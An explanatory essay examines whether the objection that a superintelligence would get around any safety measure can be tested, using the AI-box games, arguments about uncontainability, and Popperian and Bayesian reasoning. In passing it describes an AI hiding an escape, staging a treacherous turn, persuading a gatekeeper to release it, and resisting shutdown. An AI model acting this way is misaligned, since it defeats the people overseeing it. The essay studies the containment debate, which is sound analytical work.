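# Can the Claim That a Superintelligence Would Get Around Any Safety Measure Be Tested?

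## What is the objection, and why is it called untestable?

In debates about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people object to almost every proposed precaution by saying that a superintelligence would get around it. This is the circumvention objection, or "the objection" for short. People raise it against isolated computers, monitoring and testing before release. Critics call it untestable because whoever raises it can explain away any precaution that works. Whether the critics are right depends on what the objector means, because people use much the same words to make several different claims.

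In a hypothetical case, an engineer proposes to keep a new AI system on a computer with no network connection and a single text channel to the people who built it. A colleague objects that a superintelligence would get around these restrictions. The engineer tests them anyway with the most capable system she has, and after a month it has not escaped. Her colleague doesn't change his mind, because he says that system was not smart enough.

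A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an online reference entry on AI alignment, uses a stricter definition that requires better performance than any human on every cognitive problem. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that meets either definition, which is the first difficulty with testing. A *safety measure* is anything people put in place to stop an AI system from causing a specified harm. *Circumvention* means that the system causes the harm while the measure is in place. The system can do this without breaking anything, for example by persuading a guard to open a locked door.

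A claim is *falsifiable* if someone can describe in advance a possible observation that would disprove it. For example, the claim that no hairpin will open a certain padlock is falsifiable, because a single hairpin that opened it would disprove the claim.

### The escape clause

The engineer's colleague has an answer for every result of her test. If the measure holds, the colleague says that the system wasn't intelligent enough and that a more intelligent one would have got past it. If the measure fails, the colleague takes this as confirming the objection, especially since a system well short of superintelligence defeated it. And if the measure only seems to hold, the colleague says the system may be hiding a failure. It may have already got out unnoticed, or it may be behaving well until misbehaving would benefit it, which writers on AI call the treacherous turn. These three answers make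 up the escape clause.

Each of the three replies is reasonable on its own. A safety measure that holds a weak system for a month may not hold a strong one, so its success is thin evidence. A failure is real evidence too, and concealment is at least possible for any system that can model the people watching it. But if someone is ready to use all three replies, an engineer can't run any test that could change that person's mind.

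The clause also combines two rival explanations of the same quiet month, that the system was too weak to get out and that it was clever enough to fake staying in. The first would lead the engineer to test a more capable system, and the second would lead her to look harder at the one she has. An objector who does not choose between them has not yet explained the result.

Whether the claim can be tested also depends on what "smart enough" means. If the colleague measures intelligence by something other than escape, such as scores on hard programming problems, he can say how high a score a system needs to get out, and he can turn out to be wrong. But if escape is his only sign that a system was smart enough, his claim is true by definition, and the engineer learns nothing from it about her computer.

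### The objection in use

The standard form of the objection dates from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, set it out as a conversation between two people. One proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but "a transhuman AI would just convince you to let it out". The restriction to minds above the human level came before any test, so nobody added it to explain away a bad result. But it also meant that the claim did not cover any system that anyone could have tested in 2002.

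The conversation ends with a challenge, which Yudkowsky then carried out. He played the AI over a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, the person with the power to release it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If he refused to the end, Yudkowsky paid him. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and Yudkowsky writes in *shut up and do the impossible* that both let him out. People later offered Yudkowsky stakes in the thousands of dollars. By his own description, reproduced in the encyclopaedia entry *AI-box experiment*, he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

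After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules that barred the AI's player from offering real money or winning by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type the words of release in answer to another question. He had already kept to both limits voluntarily. The players could publish only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the rest kept secret because he expected anyone who read the winning argument to insist that it would not have worked on them. The encyclopaedia entry records the complaint that hiding the notes of an experiment goes against scientific method. The complaint is fair, because nobody outside the games can judge whether the winning method depended on the volunteer, the rules or something a machine could repeat.

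These games are a good test of a gatekeeper's claim that no words could persuade him to open the box. A volunteer who says this and then opens it for a human being has learned that he was wrong. The games are weaker evidence about what a transhuman mind could do. When Yudkowsky lost, he could fairly say that he is not a transhuman mind, so a win for the AI's player counted for the objection and a loss hardly counted against it. This imbalance comes from having a person play the AI and does not imply bad faith, but it means that no run of results could have refuted the claim about transhuman minds. Yudkowsky calls the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right for five games with secret transcripts.

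Objectors seldom name the route a superintelligence would take, and they argue that this is because people cannot imagine or search through all the options open to a more capable mind. Arbital calls this *cognitive uncontainability*. In the strong version, people might not recognise the superintelligence's solution even if someone showed it to them beforehand, just as an eleventh-century reader would not understand the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. On this view, an objector cannot answer an engineer who asks "how, exactly, would it get out?", even if the objection is right.

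According to Arbital, though, the argument applies only to "rich" problems, those on which more thinking keeps turning up better answers. Noughts and crosses is not rich, since a person can work through the whole game, and a superintelligence would play it no better than a careful child. But the game becomes rich if the player may bribe or distract a human opponent, because much of human psychology is not understood. Much of the dispute over isolated computers is about whether containing a superintelligence is a rich problem. The engineer thinks her system is closed, like noughts and crosses, while her colleague argues that a superintelligence could manipulate the people around it.

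It is also not entirely clear which systems the argument is about. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that it shifts between two pictures, one in which the danger comes from extremely powerful agents and another in which the main difficulties arise at intermediate levels, with systems better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The difference matters a lot for testing, because engineers can try a measure against an intermediate system as soon as one exists, but nobody can try it against an agent that exists only by definition.

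The objection has since spread beyond specialist publications, sometimes in a stronger form. An essay in Scientific American argues that imperfect safeguards are unacceptable because a superintelligence would be clever enough to "exploit any tiny hole, no matter how small". It concludes that if safeguards will always have holes, efforts at safer AI merely enable irresponsible development. This argument depends on the word "any". Some holes are too small for anyone to use, and the quoted claim gives no way to tell which ones.

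A more careful use of the objection appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It describes a specific way out of the box. It argues that people build a superintelligence to get things they could not invent themselves, and that whatever it invents becomes a channel to the outside. Checking the invention would be like checking a machine from an advanced alien race with a motive to deceive. The supplement adds that boxing now "seems rather quaint", because AI companies are busy connecting their systems to the internet. This is a separate argument about whether anyone will use the measure. An observer can check that by looking at what companies do, and the argument would hold even if the box were perfect.

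Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the objection in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, arguing that no procedure can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed that no single method can answer this question for all programs. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever carry out some unsafe action. For any program P, we could write a second program that first runs P and then carries out the unsafe action. The second program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No such checker can exist.

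The proof is sound, but it concerns only a checker that must give the right verdict on every possible program. An engineer needs much less, because she can refuse to run any program her checker fails to clear, or restrict what the computer can do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, therefore argues that the result does not rule out practical work on safety. No experiment could refute the theorem, but it does not imply that any particular measure will fail.

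### The demand for a testable hypothesis

The best-known complaint came in June 2023 from the investor Marc Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the position of those who fear extinction from AI "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said these questions go mostly unanswered, apart from the retort that he cannot prove extinction won't happen.

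The retort is a poor answer, since nobody can prove that about most things. But Andreessen's own position has the same weakness. He holds that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error because AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He names no observation that would lead him to give this up, so if a claim without a stated test is unscientific, his claim is unscientific too.

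His question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three. Applied to a safety measure, it asks for the failure threshold, the lowest level of capability at which that measure stops working. The engineer's colleague has assumed all along that her isolated computer has one, and that her test fell below it. If he could say roughly where it lies, and on what scale, she would have something to check. (It is possible that some measures have no failure threshold at all, which is precisely what an objector denies.)

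Others have made the same complaint. segyges's reading list of critics, *against doom and pause ai*, includes *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments as a whole.

### One objection and the whole case

Andreessen, like Barnett and colleagues, attacks the whole case that AI could destroy humanity, and the circumvention objection is only one part of that case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine essay on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The objection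 supports the third premise but not the second, since a system able to get around every safety measure might have no reason to try.

Critics who call the whole case untestable usually object to its structure. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, describes many separate paths to disaster, and a sceptical reader may feel that whenever one path is ruled out, defenders will simply point to another. There are decent answers to this objection. Aircraft can also crash in many ways, and nobody calls aviation safety unfalsifiable because engineers fix one fault and then look for the next. If the list of paths is finite, a critic can work through it. Evidence can also make each path less likely without ruling it out, which is how most beliefs about the future change. Some premises can be refuted outright. For example, anyone who demonstrates a method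 for making a superintelligence safe has refuted the premise that nobody knows one. Defenders of the case can still concede that it would have earned more trust if its proponents had made bold short-term predictions that came true.

These answers don't apply well to the circumvention objection. A critic can examine each named way around a safety measure, but the objector can always appeal to "some way that nobody has thought of", and cognitive uncontainability is an argument for never ruling that out. So the objection may be untestable even if evidence supports the wider case. For example, if researchers found that AI systems resist being switched off, that would support the premise about such systems' goals but leave open whether the engineer's computer can contain one.

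The reverse can happen too. Two people could test the claim "This system will persuade this gatekeeper to let it out within two hours" in an afternoon, whatever one thinks of predictions about the end of humanity. If the gatekeeper held out, that version of the objection would be false, but someone could consistently go on believing the wider case on the grounds that companies do not keep their systems in boxes anyway. Deciding whether the whole case is testable therefore does not settle whether the objection is. That depends on which versions of the objection rule out some possible observation, and what test could produce that observation.

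## Which versions of the objection could an observation refute?

The engineer's colleague told her that a superintelligence would get around her isolated computer. An observation could refute some readings of his claim but not others. Which ones it could refute depends mostly on how they use the words "all" and "some". Philosophers of science had studied how these words affect whether a claim can be tested decades before anyone argued about confining AI.

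### One black swan

Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, distinguished claims that observations can refute from claims that they can only prove. "All swans are white" covers every swan, so one black swan refutes it, but no number of white swans can prove it. One black swan would prove "Somewhere there is a black swan", but no search can refute it, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns. Popper concluded that scientific laws are prohibitions. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* restates the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute.

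If the engineer says that no system will ever get out of her computer, she is making a sufficiency claim, a claim that a measure is enough to prevent a specified harm, and one escape would refute it. If her colleague says that some system would get out some day, one escape would prove him right, but no period without one could refute his claim. Cormac Herley, a computer-security researcher, has shown that claims of insecurity without a time limit have this problem in general. The colleague may still be right, because a claim can be true even if no one can refute it. For example, black swans existed in Australia before Europeans saw them there, when Europeans had no way to refute their existence.

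### Claims with both "all" and "some"

J. W. N. Watkins, a follower of Popper at the London School of Economics, examined what he called "all-and-some" statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). His main example, taken from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is "Every substance has a solvent". No finite set of observations can verify or refute this statement. If a chemist dissolves a lump of gold, she still has every other substance to check. If she fails, the right solvent may be one she hasn't tried.

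Watkins compared such claims to the claim that a house is haunted. A ghost-watcher who hears rustling and sees a moving shape has some support for the claim, but one who sees nothing hasn't refuted it, because ghosts are often invisible. This is very close to the escape clause. Banno (2020) gives a more modern comparison in *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*, an online synopsis of Watkins's 1958 paper of the same title. Someone believes that there is a flying saucer at a US military base, and when searchers find nothing at any known base, he replies that it is at a secret one.

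But plenty of ordinary knowledge has the same all-and-some form. Watkins thought "Everybody has a mother" was testable because it comes with directions for finding the mother. An investigator can trace a person's life back to its beginning and look for the woman he was joined to by an umbilical cord. If he had started life in a test tube and never been joined to anyone, the claim would be false. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" comes with no directions, so failing to find one, even over a lifetime, doesn't count against it.

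Hempel objected that physicists accept a statement of this form, that every elementary particle has an antiparticle. Watkins's *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958) answers that this hypothesis also came with directions for testing it. Together with a description of the apparatus, it led to the prediction that the cyclotron at Berkeley would record certain events about once an hour. Mongin's *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) adds that Watkins's argument applies only when the range of things under discussion is unlimited. A chemist with ten substances, ten liquids and an agreed time for each trial could try all hundred pairs.

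Watkins also quantified the value of a search. If there is a mermaid in a region that someone can explore completely, he is certain to find her. If he can explore only a random tenth of it, his chance is 0.1. As the region grows without limit, the share he can explore shrinks and his chance approaches zero. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's search for a flaw in her box. If she has a complete list of the ways a signal could leave the computer, she can check them all. If her testers try a random tenth of the list, they have one chance in ten of finding a single flaw. If nobody can say what belongs on the list, their failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that there is none.

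### Five readings

Let *m* stand for a safety measure, *c* for a level of capability, and D(*c*, *m*) for the claim that any system at level *c* defeats measure *m*. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". The colleague could mean any of the following.

| In words | In symbols | What would verify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every measure, some level of intelligence defeats it | ∀*m* ∃*c* D(*c*, *m*) | No observation, since people can always devise another measure | No observation, since a higher level might succeed |
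| One level of intelligence defeats every measure | ∃*c* ∀*m* D(*c*, *m*) | No observation, for the same reason | No observation, unless the speaker names the level |
| This measure fails at or above level *c* | D(*x*, *m*) for every *x* ≥ *c*, with *m* and *c* named | Nothing conclusively, though repeated failures support it | One system at or above *c* that the measure holds |
| This measure fails with probability *p* at level *c* | P(a system at level *c* defeats *m*) = *p*, with all three named | Nothing conclusively, though a failure rate near *p* supports it | Nothing conclusively, but a rate far from *p* counts heavily against it |
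| "Sufficiently intelligent" means able to defeat the measure | "*c* is sufficient for *m*" means D(*c*, *m*) | It needs no evidence, because it is true by definition | Nothing |

The claims in the first two rows differ only in the order of the symbols, and people easily confuse them. For example, if a single master key opens every lock, then every lock has a key, but every lock can have a key without there being a master key.

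Suppose that every measure fails at some level of capability, but that engineers can always build a better one before systems reach that level. Then the claim in the first row is true, yet each level still has a measure that works. Anyone who concludes that nothing could contain a superintelligence therefore needs the master-key claim, which a list of past measures that each failed at its own level does not establish.

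The master-key claim becomes refutable once the speaker specifies the system's level of intelligence, and calling it a "superintelligence" partly does this. If someone built a superintelligence and one safety measure held it, the claim that any such system defeats every measure would be false. Nobody can run this test today, but that doesn't make the claim untestable in principle. Popper allowed that theories can become testable later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this had happened to Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first made no prediction that could have refuted it. The phrase "far exceeds" in the definition of a superintelligence weakens the test, since an objector could always reply that the system didn't exceed humans by far enough.

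Yudkowsky's original 2002 claim, that a transhuman AI would talk its way out of sealed hardware, is more testable than its reputation suggests. It specifies a safety measure and a level of intelligence, so it belongs in the third row. A single AI of more than human intelligence that tried to talk its way out and failed would refute the claim, if people could agree on what counts as more than human.

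If a claim gives the box a chance of failing that is neither zero nor one, any run of results is possible, but some runs are so unlikely that it would be unreasonable to go on believing the claim. If the colleague says that the box fails nine times in ten against systems at a stated level, the chance of it holding ten times in a row is one in ten billion. If he says that it fails one time in ten, the chance is about 35 per cent, so ten successes in a row are only weak evidence against him. The engineer would need 29 in a row to bring that figure below 5 per cent. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which attempts by ten copies of the same system are not, since the copies may all overlook the same way out.

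All five readings also treat capability as a single number. A real system might be excellent at writing code but poor at persuading guards, so its level relative to a given box would depend on which ability the box is meant to resist.

### Asserting one reading and defending another

A speaker can drift between these readings without noticing. Suppose the colleague says in January, "This box won't hold next year's system." He has named a measure and, roughly, a level of intelligence, and if he is right, the engineer's employer has a good reason to cancel the project. But next year's system stays in the box. The colleague explains that he meant a *sufficiently* intelligent system, so now he claims only that some level of intelligence would defeat the box. When the engineer asks how intelligent is sufficient, the colleague answers, "Intelligent enough to get out," and so no longer claims anything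 about the box.

Each step makes his position harder to attack, but it also takes away the employer's reason to cancel. Even if the box would fail at some unstated level, it could still hold every system anyone will ever build. If the colleague still recommends cancellation as firmly as he did in January, he is relying on a claim he no longer defends.

Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake. They correctly show that no observation could refute the claim that every measure fails at some level of capability, but then also dismiss the prediction about next year's system, which is testable and may be true. It seems fairest to judge speakers by the reading their recommendation depends on, even if they find another easier to defend.

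### "Sufficiently intelligent" by definition

Biologists have had a similar argument about "survival of the fittest", a phrase Herbert Spencer coined in 1864 after reading Darwin. If "the fittest" just means those that survive, the phrase means that the survivors survive, and no fossil or experiment could contradict it. This worried Popper for years, and in his autobiography he called Darwinism a metaphysical research programme rather than a testable theory. He took this back in a lecture published in 1978, saying that biologists could state natural selection in a form that was far from circular, and that in this form it was testable and even had exceptions.

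A biologist can avoid this circularity by measuring fitness by something other than survival. She can score moths on how closely their colour matches the bark of local trees, predict that birds will eat fewer of the well-matched ones, and then count the moths to see whether she was right. Similarly, "a sufficient dose of arsenic kills" is useful, even though it sounds like a definition, because chemists can weigh arsenic without first seeing who dies. The engineer's colleague would need a measure of ability that does not depend on whether the system escapes.

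Watkins argued that all-and-some statements need not be disguised definitions. The statement that every substance has a solvent conflicts with a testable hypothesis, "Gold is insoluble", and a definition conflicts with no hypothesis about the world. Someone who makes the statement is therefore doing more than refusing to call anything a substance unless it dissolves.

Based on his argument, we can ask the colleague whether he would give up his claim if physicists established a law that made escape from this box impossible for any system. If he would, he is making a factual claim, though it may be hard to test. If he would only reply that no system is then sufficiently intelligent, he is treating the ability to escape as part of the definition of "sufficiently intelligent".

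### What a test takes for granted

Even a claim with a named measure and a named level does not produce a prediction on its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a predicted result fails to appear, the experiment shows only that at least one of the propositions behind the prediction is wrong, and does not show which. To predict that a system will get out of the engineer's box within a month, the colleague has to assume several things besides his claim:

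- the system has the ability that its level is supposed to indicate;
- it has a motive to get out;
- a month is long enough;
- the conditions of the test give it an opportunity.

If a system stays contained during a test, someone who claims that a superintelligence would get around any safety measure can keep the claim and reject one of the test's other assumptions instead. Sometimes this is justified. For example, the test may assume that the system is trying to escape, but a system that nobody has given a reason to leave may stay even when nothing is stopping it.

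Popper accepted that scientists do this all the time, and he judged them by what they do next. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying what those people had done or what to expect next.

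The colleague can follow the astronomers' example. If he thinks the system lacked a motive, he can predict that it will get out once the engineer gives it a task it can finish only from outside. She can then set the task and see whether it gets out. If he mentions motive only after a month without an escape, and predicts nothing from it, he has only protected his claim from refutation.

The engineer can use Duhem's point too. If a system escapes, she can blame a badly fitted cable or a careless guard and insist that nobody has yet tested the measure itself. Her claim that the measure is sufficient is refutable in logic, but she can defend it indefinitely by treating each escape as a fault in how the measure was implemented.

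Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a jury, which follows known rules to reach a verdict that may later prove mistaken. The engineer and her colleague could write down the system's level of ability, the instruction to get out, the length of the test, the channels left open and what counts as a proper installation. Yudkowsky's games with volunteer gatekeepers fixed the time, channel and motive beforehand, but not the level of ability.

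Telling the system to get out gives it a motive during the test, so the test can't show whether it would have tried without being told to. The colleague's claim that it *could* get out and the claim that it *would* therefore need different tests.

### The exceptions that objectors grant

Yudkowsky and the other contributors to Arbital accept that there are limits to what intelligence can do. They grant that a superintelligence could only draw against a careful human at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They also list an example from chemistry among the arguments against the strong version of uncontainability. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know the molecular dynamics that produce them, so it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold using non-radioactive reagents.

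A vault that opens only when someone turns a lead bar into gold by ordinary chemistry has no level at which it fails, as long as the thief has to use the lock. Taken at face value, this example refutes the claim that every measure fails at some level. The refutation comes from a well-tested law rather than a single observation, just as an established law that gold is insoluble would refute the claim that every substance has a solvent. So even the factual reading of the objection that is hardest to refute can be refuted by theory, which can itself be refuted by experiment.

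A real thief would ignore the chemistry and bribe the bank manager. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly qualifies the exception for noughts and crosses, which no longer holds if the machine can use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Yudkowsky therefore says in *Logical game* that, for an indisputable exception, people must generally imagine a purely logical version of noughts and crosses, in which the universe consists only of the board and the two players. That exception does not cover any physical computer that plays the game.

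The remaining, narrower objection is that intelligence gets around any measure in a "rich" domain. The reference entry *Rich domain* defines the term more precisely by two conditions, which a domain can meet to different degrees relative to human intelligence. First, the domain has too many possible strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to search for all the best ones. Second, people's knowledge of how the domain works does not let them easily rule out a given event. The entry places examples on a scale from logical noughts and crosses, through logical chess and Go, to real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the real world.

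This restores some content. The engineer can investigate both conditions for her own box by listing its channels and working out what physics allows through each. The objector also takes a risk when he calls a domain narrow, because he would be wrong if a system then won there by a route that had looked impossible. But he takes that risk only in the cases he has conceded. For rich domains, he still claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat any measure, and he sets no limit on how intelligent it might need to be, so a measure that holds there still doesn't refute him.

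The word "rich" can also protect the objection from refutation, as "sufficiently intelligent" did. If the engineer's box holds for ten years, the colleague can say that its domain wasn't rich. It is also hard to say in advance which domains are rich. *Logical game* supports its strict standard by observing that everything interacts with everything else, so that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. The pull is real, but nobody can steer the Moon with a pebble, and the same physics shows how tiny the pull is. By the definition in *Rich domain*, a known bound like this is a reason to call a domain narrow. A better example in the same entry is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which turned transistors into a radio as part of a clock circuit. The physical device made possible an option that was not in the intended design.

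*Rich domain* advises designers to assume that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning, and to be conservative about which domains they call narrow. This is sensible advice for someone building a box, but a cautious assumption is not evidence that the loophole exists. If the colleague wants the distinction between rich and narrow domains to make his claim more testable, he has to say which domains are rich before anyone runs a test, and give reasons that don't depend on the result. Even then, a measure that held in a rich domain would refute his claim only if he had also named the capability level at which he expected it to fail.

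## If a measure holds, does that count against the objection?

Evidence can make a claim less likely without refuting it. Suppose a detective thinks a ten-room house is as likely to be empty as to have someone hiding in it, and that each room is an equally likely hiding place. He searches nine rooms and finds nobody. Someone could still be in the tenth room, but the detective should now put the chance of that at one in eleven. The engineer's month without an escape may also make her colleague's claim less likely, by an amount that depends on how likely he thought an escape was before the test began.

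### Bayes' rule and expected evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after someone has made an observation *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability that someone gives the hypothesis before seeing *E*. P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of seeing *E* if *H* is true. Seeing *E* raises the probability of *H* if *E* is more likely under *H* than it is overall.

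The hypothesis can be true with *E* happening or without it. Adding the two cases together gives:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two probabilities someone could end up with. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if seeing *E* would raise the probability of *H*, not seeing *E* must lower it. This is a case of the law of total expectation. Yudkowsky called it *conservation of expected evidence* in a 2007 essay of the same name.

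Let *H* be the claim that some level of intelligence defeats this box. An escape during the test would make *H* certain, so a month without one must make *H* less likely, unless the colleague was already certain of *H* or certain that this system would not escape. If he had any doubt about *H*, he can say that the month without an escape is no evidence about *H* only if he was sure beforehand that the box would hold.

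Before the test, the engineer can ask the objector how likely he thinks an escape is. Suppose he gives *H* a probability of 0.8. If he gives an escape in this test a probability of 0.02, a month without one should lower his probability for *H* only slightly, to just under 0.80. If he gives an escape a probability of 0.3, the same result should lower it to 0.71. His complaint that the system was too weak amounts to saying that his probability of an escape was low, and it is more convincing if he says so before the test.

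Yudkowsky's main example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee described how accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also took a virtuous life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one of these arguments, and it might sound reasonable. The escape clause is similarly hard to notice, because each test gives an objector only one result to explain.

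### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, takes a wartime case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren told a congressional committee in San Francisco that California was in danger of sabotage by its Japanese residents. (The essay calls him governor, but he was still the state's attorney general.) California had seen no sabotage since the attack on Pearl Harbor less than three months earlier. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to the transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*. He thought it showed that the enemy was saving its saboteurs for a coordinated attack.

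Yudkowsky replies that saboteurs might well lie low, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. The months without sabotage were therefore evidence that no network existed.

This is correct, but Warren has a better defence than the essay gives him. When the committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early, Warren agreed, and added that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the authorities and prevented a serious attack later. He was comparing patient saboteurs with careless ones, and the quiet months were evidence for patient ones over careless ones. Suppose he put the probability of no network at 0.1, a careless network at 0.6 and a patient one at 0.3, and thought a careless network had an even chance of showing itself by February. After the quiet months, the probability of a patient network should rise from 0.3 to 0.43.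 But the probability of no network should also rise, from 0.1 to 0.14, so the probability of a network of either kind should fall from 0.9 to 0.86.

A reader makes a similar point in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a later discussion of the essay. If we would expect about the same amount of sabotage from a secretive network as from no network, seeing none doesn't change the relative odds of the two, and the argument depends on the priors.

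So Warren could have become more worried about a coordinated attack without being inconsistent. His mistake was that he didn't also count the quiet as evidence that no attack was planned. He made the same mistake after asking roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. He found it "almost unbelievable" that none had, and didn't mention that the residents might have had nothing to report.

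### Eight levels of capability

The engineer's colleague can make the legitimate part of Warren's argument too. Suppose there are eight levels of capability, and a measure that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. Before any tests, he and the engineer agree on a probability of 0.2 that her measure never fails, and 0.1 for each level that it first fails there. She then tests one level at a time. They assume each test shows correctly whether the measure held, though it might not if the system could conceal an escape.

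If the measure holds at level 3, its threshold can't be 1, 2 or 3. The remaining possibilities started with a total probability of 0.7, made up of 0.2 for "never fails" and 0.1 for each of the five thresholds left. By Bayes' rule, we divide each of these by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. "Never fails" rises to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and failure at the next level rises to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

| Measure has held up to | Never fails | Fails at some level | Fails at the next level | Fails at level 8 |
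|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Level 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Level 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Level 7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Level 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

The probability that some level defeats the measure falls from 0.8 to 0.5 by the time the measure has held at level 6. If the colleague accepted the starting figures, he can't deny that his claim has become less likely without breaking the rules of probability. He can correctly say that "fails at level 8" has become more likely, as "patient saboteurs" did for Warren, but this is only because the lower thresholds have been ruled out, and the probability of "never fails" has risen in the same proportion.

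The chance of failure at the next level also goes up, from one in ten before the first test to one in three before the last. So the engineer can become more confident in her measure and still have more reason to worry about the next test. This happens because the remaining chance of failure is spread over fewer levels, and it would not happen on every prior.

Conservation of expected evidence holds at each step. After level 3, the measure has a 6/7 chance of holding at level 4, which would raise the probability of "never fails" from 0.29 to 0.33, and a 1/7 chance of failing, which would reduce it to zero. Weighted by their chances, these results still average 0.29. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) describes the same pattern for any universal law. Someone who believes the law can be fairly sure that the next observation will raise their confidence slightly,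 but a small chance of a very large fall balances that likely rise.

In *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*, a reader suspects that the remark in the title breaks Yudkowsky's own rule. According to Demski, people may predict which way they will probably change their minds next, but they should not expect their view to shift in either direction on average. If Yudkowsky expected new facts to make him more pessimistic on average, he should already have been more pessimistic.

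### What low-level tests cannot separate

"Never fails" starts out twice as likely as "fails at level 8" and is still twice as likely after seven successful tests. Both hypotheses imply that the measure will hold at every level up to 7, so no result below level 8 can favour one over the other. If level 8 is the first superintelligent level, the engineer could tell them apart by testing only if she built the kind of system that she and her colleague are worried about. To that extent, his objection that she has only tested weak systems is right.

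He might also have started from a different prior, with 0.8 on a threshold of exactly level 8 and 0.2 on "never fails". Then he could legitimately have stayed at 0.8 after seven successful tests, but only because he expected every one of those successes. If the measure then failed at level 2, that would prove that some level defeats it, but he couldn't claim to have expected the failure, because he had been wrong about which level it would be.

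### Patients who have not relapsed

Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who may be cured. If a cancer trial ends after five years, some patients will not have relapsed, and the statisticians know only that any relapse would come later. They call such observations right-censored. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) notes that nobody can distinguish the cured patients from the uncured ones whose records end before they relapse.

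The usual model, as set out by Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, is:

*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *S*₀(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time *t*, *p* is the share who are cured, and *S*₀(*t*) is the share of uncured patients who have not relapsed by then. A patient who has not relapsed by time *t* has a *p*/*S*(*t*) chance of being cured. The engineer's calculation is the same, with levels of capability in place of time. Her *p* is 0.2, and at level 3 five of the eight possible thresholds are left, so *S*₀ is 5/8 and the formula gives 0.29 again.

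Silva-Resende and colleagues cite a definition that puts the "time to cure" at the moment when this probability reaches 0.95. The engineer's measure would not meet that standard until it had held at level 8, since the probability after level 7 is only 0.67.

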